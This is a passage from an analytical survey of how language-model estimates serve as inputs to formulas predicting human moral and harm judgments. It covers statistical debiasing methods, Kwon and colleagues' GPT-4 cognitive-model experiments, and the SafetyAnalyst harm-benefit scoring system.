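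Moderate changes in the weights hardly change the ranking. Suppose the right weights for two uncorrelated, standardized inputs are 2 and 1. A score that weights both inputs equally still has a correlation of 3/√10, or about 0.95, with the correctly weighted score. Equal weights also can't overfit a small sample, and they aren't affected by the shrinkage that made people seem to care three times as much about numbers as about severity.

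But equal weights can't show how much people care about each input, and they give a badly measured input as much influence as a well measured one. They are also better suited to ranking acts than to deciding whether one is acceptable, because standardizing the inputs removes their absolute level. For example, a sum of standardized harms has no natural point at which $1,000 becomes enough to compensate the neighbour.

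### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

Newer statistical methods use human labels to correct the results of an analysis instead of each estimate. In prediction-powered inference, the corrected average is:

corrected average = model's average on all items + average of (human − model) on the labelled items

Suppose a model rates the harm in 10,000 vignettes and its average rating is 6.0. People rate a random 200 of them and average 5.0, while the model averages 6.2 on the same 200. The model rated the sample 1.2 higher than people did, so the corrected average is 6.0 − 1.2 = 4.8. This correction gives the right answer on average, however biased the model is, because comparing the two sets of ratings on a random sample estimates the bias.

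*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) warns that replacing the model's ratings with human ones where they exist can still leave bias in the results. In the example, this replacement would correct only 2% of the vignettes.

The benefit of adding the model's ratings depends on how well they predict the human ones. If the unlabelled set is much larger than the labelled set, n human ratings combined with the model's ratings give an estimate about as precise as n/(1 − R²) human ratings alone, where R is the correlation between the model's ratings and the human ones. At the correlation of 0.81 that Pinto and colleagues found for cybersecurity risks, 200 human ratings would be as useful as about 580. At the 0.64 that Le Jeune and colleagues found for harmful stereotypes, they would be as useful as about 340.

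Actual gains have been smaller in surveys. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, applied the method to 83 questions from two large US surveys. For estimating averages, conventional machine learning helped as much as adding about 7% to 12% more respondents. Language models helped less, and gains were generally smaller for regression coefficients. The task was difficult because the models had to predict people's answers from facts such as age and income. A model rating a vignette has the vignette itself, so its ratings could be much more useful.

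A poor model can also make the result less precise than human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the model's labels by an adjustable weight. A suitable weight ensures the estimate is at least as precise as one from human labels alone, and a weight of zero leaves out the model's labels. But the improvement was marginal when *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) tested this version on language models' preferences, which correlated only weakly with people's.

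Design-based supervised learning is a related method that builds a corrected value for every item:

corrected value = predicted + (labelled / π) × (human − predicted)

"Predicted" is the human rating that a statistical model expects, given the language model's label. "Labelled" is 1 if a person has rated the item and 0 otherwise, and π is the item's chance of being selected for a human rating. Suppose ten vignettes all have a predicted harm of 6, and a person rates one of them, chosen at random, as 5. The rated vignette's corrected value is 6 + (1/0.1) × (5 − 6), or −4, and the other nine stay at 6, so the average of all ten is 5.

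The method corrects averages and weights over a whole dataset, but it can't provide a formula with the severity of a particular harm. A harm of −4, for example, makes no sense for a single vignette.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on four text datasets, using labels from models that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. On average, both methods came closer to the results of a fully human-labelled dataset than a small human-labelled sample did alone. Design-based supervised learning usually did better than the other method, but on a dataset about misinformation it did worse than the human-labelled sample alone, and the researchers couldn't identify why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.

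That minimum makes the methods poorly suited to most existing moral datasets. MoralExceptQA, for example, has only 148 vignettes, so it would be easier to have people rate all of them. The methods would be more useful for thousands of vignettes, or for a log of requests to an AI assistant. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues used the model's labels only for the outcome of the regression, whereas a moral formula uses them as inputs. *Who Is the Regression About?* corrects an input in a similar way, by measuring the bias on hand-labelled cases and subtracting it.

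Human ratings of harm are also noisy. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, correct for this in two stages. Ordinary raters label a random sample, and an expert labels a random part of that sample. The expert's labels are used to correct the raters' labels, which are then used to correct the model's. In simulations and a partly simulated test on Wikipedia comments, this method reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels, provided that the ordinary ratings contained useful information.

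No obvious expert can settle what a moral rating should be, but a large panel's ratings could serve as the reference. For example, three people could rate every vignette in the sample, and fifty could rate a random tenth of them. The target of the correction would then be the average judgment of the population that the panel represents, which is usually what a formula for human moral judgment needs.

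## Human and GPT-4 estimates compared in the same cognitive model

The most direct way to find out how a language model's estimates affect a moral prediction is to put model and human estimates into the same formula and compare the results. Kwon and colleagues, who presented an early version of their work at a workshop in 2023, seem to be the only researchers who have done this. They used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at a temperature of zero, so the results describe a model that is now very old.

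### Three ways to use GPT-4's answers

The first experiment used the MoralExceptQA vignettes about queues, property and cannonballing. Kwon and colleagues tried three methods, each relying more on psychological theory than the one before.

In Method 1, GPT-4 read all the vignettes about one rule and listed the information that mattered for judging them. For the property cases, its list included whether Hank's son was under threat. It also chose an answer format for each item, which could be 0 or 1, a scale from −50 to 50, or any number. GPT-4 then filled in the values for each vignette in a separate chat, and a linear regression found the weights that best predicted the human judgments.

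Method 2 took the list of items from published psychology studies. For cannonballing, these included how much the child needed to jump and whether the art would be ruined. As before, GPT-4 supplied the values and a regression found the weights.

Method 3 used the same items as Method 2 but replaced the regression with a theory's formula where one existed. The property cases used the Hank rule. The queue cases used a SEP-net, a formal representation of how preferences depend on context. The cannonballing cases had no established formula, so Method 3 kept the regression for them.

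| Source of the prediction | F1 | Accuracy | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 asked for a verdict | 83.2 | 84.3% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 asked about gains and losses, then for a verdict | 67.0 | 72.1% | 0.37 |
| Method 1 | 83.6 | 83.3% | 0.10 |
| Method 2 | 84.3 | 84.1% | 0.10 |
| Method 3 | 84.3 | 84.1% | 0.11 |
| Human estimates in the theories' formulas | 88.3 | 88.1% | 0.08 |

F1 and accuracy measure how well the predictions matched the majority's verdict. The mean absolute error is the average gap between the predicted and actual shares of people who accept the act. For comparison, Jin and colleagues report that always answering "no" gets 61% of the verdicts right.

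The formulas hardly improved on GPT-4's own yes-or-no verdicts, but they were much better at predicting how divided people would be, with an error of about 0.1 instead of 0.29. Some of this advantage comes from fitting the regression weights to the human judgments, whereas GPT-4 gave its verdicts without seeing any.

Surprisingly, asking GPT-4 about gains and losses before the verdict, as Jin and colleagues had done with InstructGPT, lowered its accuracy by 12 points (second row of the table). Yet a regression that combined answers to similar questions made good predictions. This suggests that GPT-4's estimates were usable but that it combined them badly, though this comparison is also uneven because the regression had access to human judgments.

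### A gap of five vignettes

Human estimates beat GPT-4's by four points of F1, but the difference may amount to only five more correct verdicts. MoralExceptQA has 148 vignettes, but no whole number of correct answers out of 148 gives the reported accuracies of 83.33%, 84.13% or 88.1%. The only total up to 148 that fits all three is 126, with 105, 106 and 111 correct answers. If that was the total, human estimates led to 111 correct verdicts and GPT-4's to 106, though the main text doesn't mention leaving out 22 vignettes.

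The five-vignette gap could easily be due to chance. The evidence for human estimates would be strongest if the two sets of predictions disagreed on only five vignettes and the human estimates were right on all five. But if both sets were equally accurate, all five would favor the same set about 6% of the time. The evidence would be weaker if they disagreed on more vignettes, for example if the human estimates were right on 15 and GPT-4's on 10. The difference in mean absolute error, 0.11 against 0.08, is probably better evidence because it uses the size of every error, but the paper's main table gives no margin of error for it.

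Kwon and colleagues also don't mention testing the regressions on held-out vignettes, meaning ones not used to set the weights. With only 28 cannonballing vignettes, a regression with at least four inputs can fit some of the chance variation, so all the regression scores may be too high. The comparison between human and GPT-4 estimates should be less affected, because overfitting would raise the scores for both.

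Accuracy is an especially poor test of the cost estimates. A majority accepted the act in only 11 of the 54 property vignettes, so always answering "no" gets 80% of them right without any estimate of the damage. Levine and colleagues found in their 2024 study of these cases that 59.7% of participants rejected every act they were asked about, so the cost of the damage made no difference to their answers.

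### What if everyone felt free to do that?

The second experiment used vignettes about overfishing from *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020). Twenty people are fishing at a lake when a more powerful hook becomes available. In one version, up to four people can use it without affecting the fish, but if seven use it, the fish will die out. In another, these numbers are 10 and 13. John wants to use the hook. Some of the others would like to as well, but none of them will, so John's hook will do no harm.

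Many people still object when enough others want the hook. In an earlier version of the story, 76% of participants accepted John's act when nobody else wanted the hook, but only 44% did when everyone wanted it. Levine and colleagues explain this by universalization, which means judging an act by what would happen if everybody felt free to do it, rather than if everybody did it. Society would collapse if everybody became a dentist, but it doesn't collapse when everybody is free to become one, because most people don't want to.

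The combination rule compares two imaginary worlds:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

The number of people who would use the hook if they felt free to is n. U(n) is how well things go for everyone at the lake if all n people use the hook, and U(0) is how well things go if nobody does. The constant τ sets how strongly the difference between U(n) and U(0) affects the judgment. The constant β, which has a different meaning in the Hank rule, makes judgments stricter or more lenient overall.

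Suppose U(0) is 0, τ is 0.05 and β is 0. If the interested people would catch more fish without harming the stock, U(n) might be 10, and the rule predicts 62% acceptance. If they would wipe out the fish, U(n) might be −40, and the prediction falls to 12%.

Kwon and colleagues put human and GPT-4 estimates into this rule and also asked GPT-4 for a verdict directly:

| Source of the prediction | Mean absolute error | Correlation with human judgments | Accuracy |
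|---|---|---|---|
| Human estimates in the rule | 0.06 | 0.96 | 100% |
| GPT-4's estimates in the rule | 0.13 | 0.92 | 100% |
| GPT-4 asked for a verdict | 0.44 | 0.66 | 50% |

Both sets of estimates gave the right yes-or-no verdict every time, so their accuracy differed only in the predicted shares. Predictions from GPT-4's estimates were off by 13 percentage points on average, about twice as much as those from the human estimates. A perfect score on the verdicts is easier to get than it sounds, because the 2020 study had only 12 combinations of threshold and number of interested people, and most were well away from the point where the fish start to suffer.

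GPT-4's direct verdicts were much worse. Kwon and colleagues describe them as completely unresponsive to the facts that mattered, although they correlated with people's judgments at 0.66. Both can be true if GPT-4's confidence shifted slightly in the right direction but its answer never changed.

The result probably applies to only a minority of people. In the 2020 study, 55% of participants accepted John's act regardless of how many others were interested, 18% always rejected it, and 27% changed their answers. The majority of all participants would therefore accept the act in every vignette, and a model that never changed its answer would score 0% or 100%. GPT-4 scored 50%, which suggests that Kwon and colleagues predicted the judgments of the 27%. The rule can't explain the other participants' answers, whether the estimates come from people or from GPT-4.

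### When the intended answer predicts worse

Kwon and colleagues attribute the gap in the fishing experiment to the shape of the utility estimates. GPT-4's estimates closely followed the values the researchers intended. They stayed level until the number of people using the hook became harmful, then dropped. People's estimates started to fall while the number was still safe. Kwon and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's accuracy made its predictions worse, because the rule describes how people judge and people start from different estimates.

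The 2020 study supports this explanation without involving a language model. Levine and colleagues asked a separate group how much better or worse things would go for all the fishermen, from −50 to 50, if various numbers of people used the hook. They then fitted the rule twice to the judgments of the 27%, once with this group's average answers and once with an idealised curve that is flat on both sides of the threshold. The human answers fitted better, with an AIC (a measure of fit on which lower is better) of 609 against 621. Both versions have the same two constants, so a difference of 12 means that the human answers made the observed judgments about 400 times as likely. This probably overstates the evidence, since each participant contributed six judgments, but the result is in the same direction as the one for GPT-4.

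It is less clear that people were wrong, because the vignette is fictional and "accurate" here means matching the curve that the experimenters had in mind. Levine and colleagues suggest that people may have been unsure exactly where the harm would start. Suppose the vignette puts the limit at ten, nine people use the hook, and a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the fish will die out anyway. With the values from before, the expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−40) = 0, whereas the idealised curve gives 10. The reader's answer is sensible given that uncertainty, but it differs from the intended one, which assumes that the limit is exact.

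On this reading, GPT-4 estimated the outcome if everything in the story is exactly true, while the human raters estimated what they would expect at a real lake. A researcher could test this by telling raters that the limit is certain and that nobody else can ever get a hook. If their estimates still fell early, misjudgment would be a better explanation. A researcher could also add the early fall to GPT-4's estimates and see whether the error drops from 0.13 to about 0.06. Without this second test, the shape of the curve is only a plausible cause of the gap.

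### What a repair costs and what an owner wants

Kwon and colleagues found a similar pattern in the property cases. GPT-4's estimates of the cost of reversing each kind of damage correlated strongly with the true costs. People often gave higher figures, which Kwon and colleagues treat as overestimates.

However, the human figures may be estimates of the payment an owner would want, rather than the cost of repairs. The paper's main text describes no new survey about repairs, so the figures probably come from the original study's 100 raters, who estimated that payment. Economists call it willingness to accept, and it should normally be higher than the repair bill.

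Other answers suggest that people distinguish the cost of repairing damage from the price of consenting to it. In one experiment in their 2018 study, Levine and colleagues asked how much of a $1 million payment Hank should give a neighbour whose house he had painted blue. Many people said half, but many others said $5,000, which may be their estimate of the cost of repainting. When the house had been painted by accident and Hank's money was unrelated, nearly everyone who wanted Hank to help suggested a similarly small sum. The 100 raters, asked what it would take to get an owner's consent to the same paint job, gave an average of $69,200. A few huge answers may have raised that average, but a payment for consent also has to cover more than the cost of repainting.

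The owner's character can matter too. In the 2024 study, people were more likely to favour painting the house and sharing the money when the neighbour was reasonable than when the neighbour was unreasonable and very protective of the house. Repainting costs the same for both neighbours, so even a perfect estimate of that cost would not capture this difference.

GPT-4 may therefore have estimated the repair cost well, but the original Hank rule uses the payment. Refitting the weight on cost wouldn't fully correct for this difference, because sentimental value adds far more to some demands than to others. One could check this by asking GPT-4 for the payment and running the rule again.

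The mismatch also makes it hard to measure progress since InstructGPT. InstructGPT made its large errors on the payment question, while Kwon and colleagues asked GPT-4 about repairs and compared its answers with true costs. GPT-4 is surely the better estimator, but some of its apparent improvement comes from being asked an easier question.

### Predicting people or guiding decisions

A formula that predicts people's judgments needs the estimates people would make, even when those estimates are wrong. Asking a language model what a typical person would answer might therefore produce better inputs than asking for the quantity itself, but the questions quoted in Kwon and colleagues' paper all ask for the quantity.

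A formula that guides decisions needs accurate estimates. If a fishing club can safely allow nine hooks, an adviser that copies an unfounded fear would deny its members a harmless benefit. But if the limit of ten is itself a guess, the cautious human curve is closer to the truth than the flat one. In the property cases, an owner's attachment to a mural is a real loss, and a settlement that covers only the paint would leave the owner worse off. Some of what looks like human error in these experiments should therefore stay in the formula.

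A formula can also keep the weights that describe people's values and replace their mistaken beliefs with facts. It would then predict how people would judge if they were better informed, which may be what many designers of AI systems want. Kwon and colleagues' data can't show whether that prediction is right. To test it, a researcher would have to tell people the true repair costs, or the exact limit on hooks, before asking for their judgment. Some might give the same answers as before, because they object to Hank touching the house at any price.

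### Later work

No replication with a newer model seems to have appeared. The closest later study is about relationships instead of morality. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, used estimates from Llama 3.3 70B to predict what people infer from everyday acts, such as two people biting from the same burrito. The language model suggests what else the pair could have done, and rates each option for how well it meets their goal, how much effort it takes, and how much it exposes them to each other. The last rating goes into a formula for discomfort:

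discomfort = risk × (1 − I)^γ

Here I is how intimate the relationship is, from 0 to 1, and γ sets how quickly intimacy removes the discomfort. If γ is 1, sharing a burrito with a risk of 8 causes a discomfort of 6 between colleagues (I = 0.25) but only 0.8 between partners (I = 0.9). The full model uses this to infer the relationship between two people from the fact that they shared a burrito.

Chen and colleagues avoided two weaknesses of the GPT-4 study. They fitted the cognitive model's constants to all but one scenario and predicted the one left out, and they included the variation between the language model's repeated answers in the fit. They did not compare the language model's ratings with human ratings of the same quantities, so their results can show that the whole system predicts people's inferences, but not whether human ratings of risk and effort would have predicted them better.

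## SafetyAnalyst: likelihood and severity labels added up over many effects

SafetyAnalyst, which predicts whether an AI assistant can safely answer a request, adds up hundreds of estimates, whereas the Hank rule needs only one estimated cost per vignette. In *SafetyAnalyst*, Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had language models list the people an answer might affect and what might happen to them, then used a fixed formula to turn each list into a harmfulness score.

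### From a request to a score

The analysis assumes that the assistant gives a helpful, detailed answer. For the question "What instigated the Rwandan genocide of 1994?", it goes roughly as follows:

1. The language model lists the stakeholders, such as the user, genocide survivors and historians.
2. For each stakeholder, it lists actions that might do harm, in categories such as hate or violations of privacy.
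3. For each action, it lists the harmful effects on that stakeholder, choosing from 15 types that include death, passing emotions and damage to ecosystems.
4. It labels each effect's likelihood as low (below 30%), medium (30% to 70%) or high (above 70%), its extent as minor, significant, substantial or major, and its timing as immediate or later.
5. It does the same for benefits.

One harm listed for this question is that the user might be upset for a while, which has a low likelihood and a minor extent. One benefit is that the user gets accurate information, which has a high likelihood and a significant extent.

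Five large models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Llama 3.1) produced 18.5 million such features for 18,901 requests, or nearly 1,000 per request. Li and colleagues used these to train two copies of a much smaller Llama model, one to list harms and the other to list benefits. The combination rule is:

harmfulness = Σ γ · W_action · W_likelihood · W_extent · W_immediacy

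The sum covers every effect of every action on every stakeholder. Benefits count as negative, and the system classifies a request as unsafe if the total is above zero. The rule has 28 adjustable weights between 0 and 1. Sixteen are for categories of harmful action, two for the likelihood of harms, three for their extent, and five for the likelihood and extent of benefits. The last two are the discounts in γ, one for benefits and one for later effects. Li and colleagues chose the weights that best separated 250 harmful from 250 benign requests in WildJailbreak, a dataset of artificial requests.

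The finished system had an average F1 of 81.2 on public tests, compared with 71.7 for the next-best specialised system and 81.6 for GPT-4 without the formula. These scores measure final verdicts, so they don't show whether the individual labels are accurate.

### One label in the phishing example

Li and colleagues work through the request "Can you explain how phishing scams work?", which the dataset classifies as safe. These are the effects with the largest weights:

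| Who | Effect | Likelihood | Extent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at risk of phishing | Social harm | High | Significant | 0.21 |
| People at risk of phishing | Financial loss | Medium | Substantial | 0.07 |
| Businesses | Financial loss | Medium | Significant | 0.07 |
| Businesses and organisations | Accurate information, for educating customers | High | Significant | −0.13 |
| Businesses and organisations | Accurate information, for security training | High | Significant | −0.13 |
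| Users of AI models | Accurate information, for avoiding scams | High | Significant | −0.13 |

With the smaller effects included, the total is −0.05, so the system correctly classifies the request as safe, but only just.

The three harms come from the same kind of action, fraud, and are all immediate, so only likelihood and extent can make their weights differ. The two financial losses have different extents but the same weight. The social harm has three times their weight because its likelihood is high instead of medium. If the model had labelled the likelihood of the loss to businesses "high", that loss would have counted for 0.21 and the total would have risen to about 0.09. A change in the estimated probability from 69% to 71% would have been enough to make the system call the request unsafe.

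Few requests score this close to the threshold. A quarter of the WildJailbreak requests score below −1.34 and another quarter above 3.71, where changing one label would not change the verdict. But a label that does decide the verdict can be odd. In this example, the largest harm in the table, labeled more than 70% likely, is that people suffer socially because an AI model explained how phishing works.

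### Asking people whether a label is reasonable

Li and colleagues recruited 126 people to check the models' output. Each annotator saw a request, a stakeholder and an effect with its labels, and judged whether the stakeholder and effect were plausible and each label was reasonable. The table shows the range of approval rates across the five large models and the small one, excluding "unsure" answers.

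| What people judged | Harms | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| The effect is plausible | 54–72% | 49–66% |
| The likelihood label is reasonable | 68–80% | 60–78% |
| The extent label is reasonable | 68–82% | 57–68% |

The finished system uses the small model. Annotators found only 54% of the harmful effects it generated plausible, the lowest share of any model, but the formula adds up all of them.

These rates probably overstate the labels' quality, because "reasonable" is an easy standard to meet. Suppose that, of 100 people labeling a likelihood independently, 40 would choose low, 20 medium and 40 high. If the model's label is "medium" and everyone accepts a label next to their own, all 100 approve it, although only 20 would have chosen it. A program that always answered "medium" could therefore score very well. An annotator who finds an effect far-fetched can also reject the effect but approve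 its "low" likelihood, which raises the score for likelihood labels.

A rejection isn't very informative either, because unlike an independent rating, it doesn't show whether the label was too high or too low. The professionals in the cybersecurity study scored the risks themselves, so Pinto and colleagues could tell that the models' scores were 1.66 points lower on average. If the professionals had only been asked to approve the models' scores, many might have accepted them.

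Seeing a model's answer can also change a person's own answer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people assign themes to quotes from community conversations. The majority's themes overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when annotators worked without help, and by 81% to 87% when other annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions first. With text suggestions, GPT-4's F1 against the annotators' answers rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its own answers were the same. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 quotes to 19.

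Some of this increase may reflect corrections, because people can notice a theme they missed once it is suggested. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of how people label speakers' attributes, reports several cases in which a model identified something the annotators had overlooked. Its annotators answered before they saw the model's answers, so the study can distinguish corrections from deference. Lee and colleagues also kept the model's scores from their experts, so deference can't explain their low kappa. A similar check of SafetyAnalyst would hide its labels from annotators and have them choose from the same options.

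The size of the effect may be different for SafetyAnalyst, because Schroeder and colleagues' annotators labeled themes rather than likelihoods and chose from a long list instead of answering yes or no.

### Shuffled labels

Li and colleagues tested which labels matter to the verdict by shuffling one kind of label at a time across all requests. When they shuffled extent, for example, an effect labelled "major" might receive the "minor" label of an effect from another request. The table gives the F1 scores on WildJailbreak and on the two sets in WildGuardTest, one of plain requests and one of requests disguised to get past safety filters.

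| Shuffled labels | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest, plain | WildGuardTest, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8 | 90.9 | 79.6 |
| Likelihood | 76.6 | 82.0 | 74.4 |
| Extent | 89.1 | 90.7 | 80.0 |
| Immediacy | 89.3 | 90.5 | 80.5 |
| Category of action | 87.4 | 88.6 | 78.8 |

Shuffling the likelihood labels made SafetyAnalyst much worse at identifying harmful requests. Half of the WildJailbreak test requests were harmful, so a program that called every request unsafe would get an F1 of 66.7. SafetyAnalyst beat that by 22 points with the real likelihood labels and by only 10 with shuffled ones.

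Shuffling the extent labels changed almost nothing, because the fitted rule barely uses them. Significant, substantial and major harms all got the same weight, so a model could mix them up every time and the scores would barely change. Minor harms got a much lower weight, but shuffling them with the rest didn't make the results worse, perhaps because most of them also had a low likelihood and counted for little anyway. The category of action also mattered little, even though it accounts for 16 of the 28 weights.

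Extent may have mattered little because the weights were fitted to a dataset that labels each request only as harmful or benign. A rule may not need severity to separate a request for help with a crime from a harmless question. If Li and colleagues had fitted the weights to judgments of which of two harmful requests is worse, extent might have mattered much more. The extent labels may also be too noisy to be useful, since random error shrinks a fitted weight towards zero. The shuffling test can't distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't show that the labels are accurate or that severity is morally unimportant.

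The result also holds only for these weights. Li and colleagues present it as an advantage that users can adjust the weights by hand to suit their own standards. A hospital might reasonably decide to count major harms ten times as much as significant ones. Errors in the extent labels, which didn't matter under the original weights, would then affect the score, and the hospital couldn't rely on the published F1.

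The hospital would have good reason to make that change, because the rule has no weight for the type of effect. The list of effects includes death, but only its extent label, presumably "major", can distinguish it from the others. With the published weights, a death counts no more than a significant emotional harm with the same likelihood, timing and category of action.

### Category boundaries and rare catastrophes

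Labels hide differences within a category and exaggerate them at the boundary. In the phishing example, the weight triples when the likelihood rises past 70%, but doesn't change between 71% and 99%. Three of the models Potash tested gave probabilities that were inconsistent with each other by the equivalent of 7 to 9 percentage points near 50%, so an estimate close to a boundary could easily fall on either side.

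The boundary at 30% matters most for rare disasters. Low-likelihood harms got weights close to zero, so a 25% chance that somebody dies adds almost nothing to the score, while a 75% chance of a much smaller harm can count in full. Multiplying probability by a realistic number for severity would make the chance of death far outweigh the smaller harm.

The weight on unlikely harms is near zero, probably because a language model can list some unlikely harm for almost any request, including a history question, so these harms don't help to separate harmful from benign requests. The weight might have been higher if the training set had contained more requests whose only danger was a small chance of disaster.

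Li and colleagues describe one failure that shows how this could matter. Given a request for a post persuading parents to feed honey to infants under 12 months, the system missed the physical harm to the infants. The danger is infant botulism, which is serious but rare. Even if the model had listed it, the correct likelihood label would have been "low", and the harm would have added almost nothing to the score.

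Combining likelihood and severity into a single category causes a different problem, which is that unequal risks can get the same score. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) uses a scale for AI agents that runs from 3 (no risk) to 0 (likely severe risk), and both "likely mild" and "possible severe" risks score 1. If "likely" means about 70% and "possible" about 35%, these two risks are equal only if a severe outcome is twice as bad as a mild one. Losing a folder might be about twice as bad as losing a file, but having a bank account drained is far worse than that.

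### Longer lists, larger totals

Because the rule adds up effects, a model that lists more harms tends to get a larger total. Li and colleagues report the average number of stakeholders, actions per stakeholder, and effects per action for each model. Multiplying these averages gives a rough number of effects per harmful request (only a rough one, because the product of the averages needn't equal the average of the products):

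| Model | Harmful effects | Beneficial effects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 130 | 120 |
| SafetyAnalyst's small models | 210 | 200 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 240 | 290 |
| GPT-4o | 410 | 330 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 490 | 870 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 720 | 610 |

Llama 405B lists more than five times as many harms as Gemini. This alone wouldn't change many verdicts, because the threshold is zero and multiplying every harm and benefit by five doesn't change the sign of the total. The ratio of benefits to harms matters more. Claude lists almost twice as many benefits as harms, while Gemini lists about the same number of each, so weights fitted to Gemini's lists could make requests look too safe when applied to Claude's lists.

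Refitting the weights for each model corrects such average differences. When Li and colleagues did this for GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama 70B, the F1 scores on WildJailbreak were all between 88 and 92. But refitting can't help when a model splits the effects of one request more finely than those of another. In the phishing example, the model listed accurate information for businesses and organisations as two benefits, one for educating customers and one for security training. If it had listed them as one, the total would have been about 0.08 and the system would have labelled the request unsafe.

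The small model lists about 210 harmful effects for a harmful request and 90 for a benign one, so the length of the list carries some information about whether a request is harmful. This may partly explain why the system still did better than guessing after the likelihood labels were scrambled.

Lists can differ in length even under a stricter procedure. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool for engineering safety analysis that requires an entry for every way a command could be unsafe, such as coming too late. Models from five companies produced between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system. The tool fixes the number of entries per command but leaves the choice of commands to the model. Removing duplicates automatically is also difficult. When Tetteh and colleagues matched entries from different models by shared words, the match rate was 43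 to 61 percentage points lower than when they compared meanings.

One advantage of a long list is that random errors in the labels partly cancel. They cancel much less if the model raises all its labels together when a request looks alarming. With 200 effects and a correlation of 0.1 between the errors in their labels, the list averages out error only about as well as ten independent labels would.

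### A group counts once

The formula has no term for the number of people affected. "People at risk of phishing" counts as one stakeholder, and so does a single user. A scam that reaches ten people and one that reaches ten million get the same score if the lists and labels are the same. The larger scam may get a higher score if the model divides its victims into more groups, but the number of groups depends on how the model describes the victims. The groups can also overlap. A genocide survivor who lives in Rwanda belongs to two groups on the list for the history question.

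The definitions of extent partly describe breadth, with minor harms "isolated", substantial ones "widespread" and major ones "systemic". But they also cover how long a harm lasts and whether it can be undone, so two careful raters could agree on every fact and still choose different labels. The death of one person is isolated, which fits "minor", but irreversible, which fits "major". A day without internet for a whole country is widespread but easily reversed. The fitted rule also gives the top three levels equal weight, so the difference between "widespread" and "systemic" has no effect on the score.

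A separate factor for reach would avoid this. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) defines expected harm as the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its "blast radius", meaning the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars the action can reach. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a bad transfer, the bank can't recover 40% of the money, and the agent has access to $10 million, the expected harm is $40,000. With access to $20 million, it is $80,000. But adding this factor to SafetyAnalyst would also bring in all the errors in estimating numbers affected, which it avoids by leaving those numbers out.

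The paper on financial stability also calculates the probability from the risk at each step of an agent's work:

P(harm) = 1 − (1 − h)^T

Here h is the chance of a harmful action at one step and T is the number of steps before somebody checks the work. With h at 0.1%, the chance of harm is 9.5% after 100 steps and 18% after 200. SafetyAnalyst would label all three probabilities "low". By the paper's formula, the chance of harm grows slightly slower than linearly, although the paper describes the growth as faster than linear.

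Li and colleagues warn that adding up harms and benefits isn't enough for safe decisions, because some values may not fit on a common scale and some actions may matter apart from their effects. They also found that a benefit counts for only 7.59% as much as a harm, and suggest that the training labels, whether from people or models, may not fully reflect the value of a helpful answer.

### Newer systems that score likelihood and severity

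Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, used OpenAI's o3 to judge advice on health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It scored each answer from 1 to 7 for the likelihood of harm, its severity and the adequacy of the safeguards, and gave an overall safety score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7. A severity of 6 or more brings the overall score down to 2 or 3, whatever the likelihood, though good safeguards can raise it by a point. Rare catastrophes therefore still lower the score. But a one-in-a-million chance of death gets the same starting score as a one-in-four chance, which is the opposite mistake to SafetyAnalyst's.

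The judge's scores depended heavily on what it knew about the user. Answers that scored 5 for an unspecified user scored about 3 for highly vulnerable ones. In one case, a sensible weight-loss plan with regular weighing was dangerous for a 17-year-old recovering from anorexia. It is convincing that scores fall for vulnerable users, but part of the drop may come from the instructions. The judge was told to assess the likelihood of harm for the particular user and could then subtract another point if the user was highly vulnerable, so the same vulnerability could count twice. Kempermann and colleagues did not formally validate the scores against human ratings.

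*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses numbers instead of categories to model the risk of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Language models playing the part of experts estimated the probabilities and quantities in the risk model, and the researchers compared these estimates with those of human experts. The differences affected the total expected risk, and the researchers warn that using the language models' estimates may make it systematically too low. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did, so the narrower spread of their answers could make the total look more certain than it is.

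That study also includes a useful check that doesn't require knowing the true values. The risk should rise as the AI system available to attackers becomes able to do harder tasks. It always rose with the human experts' estimates but sometimes fell with the language models'.
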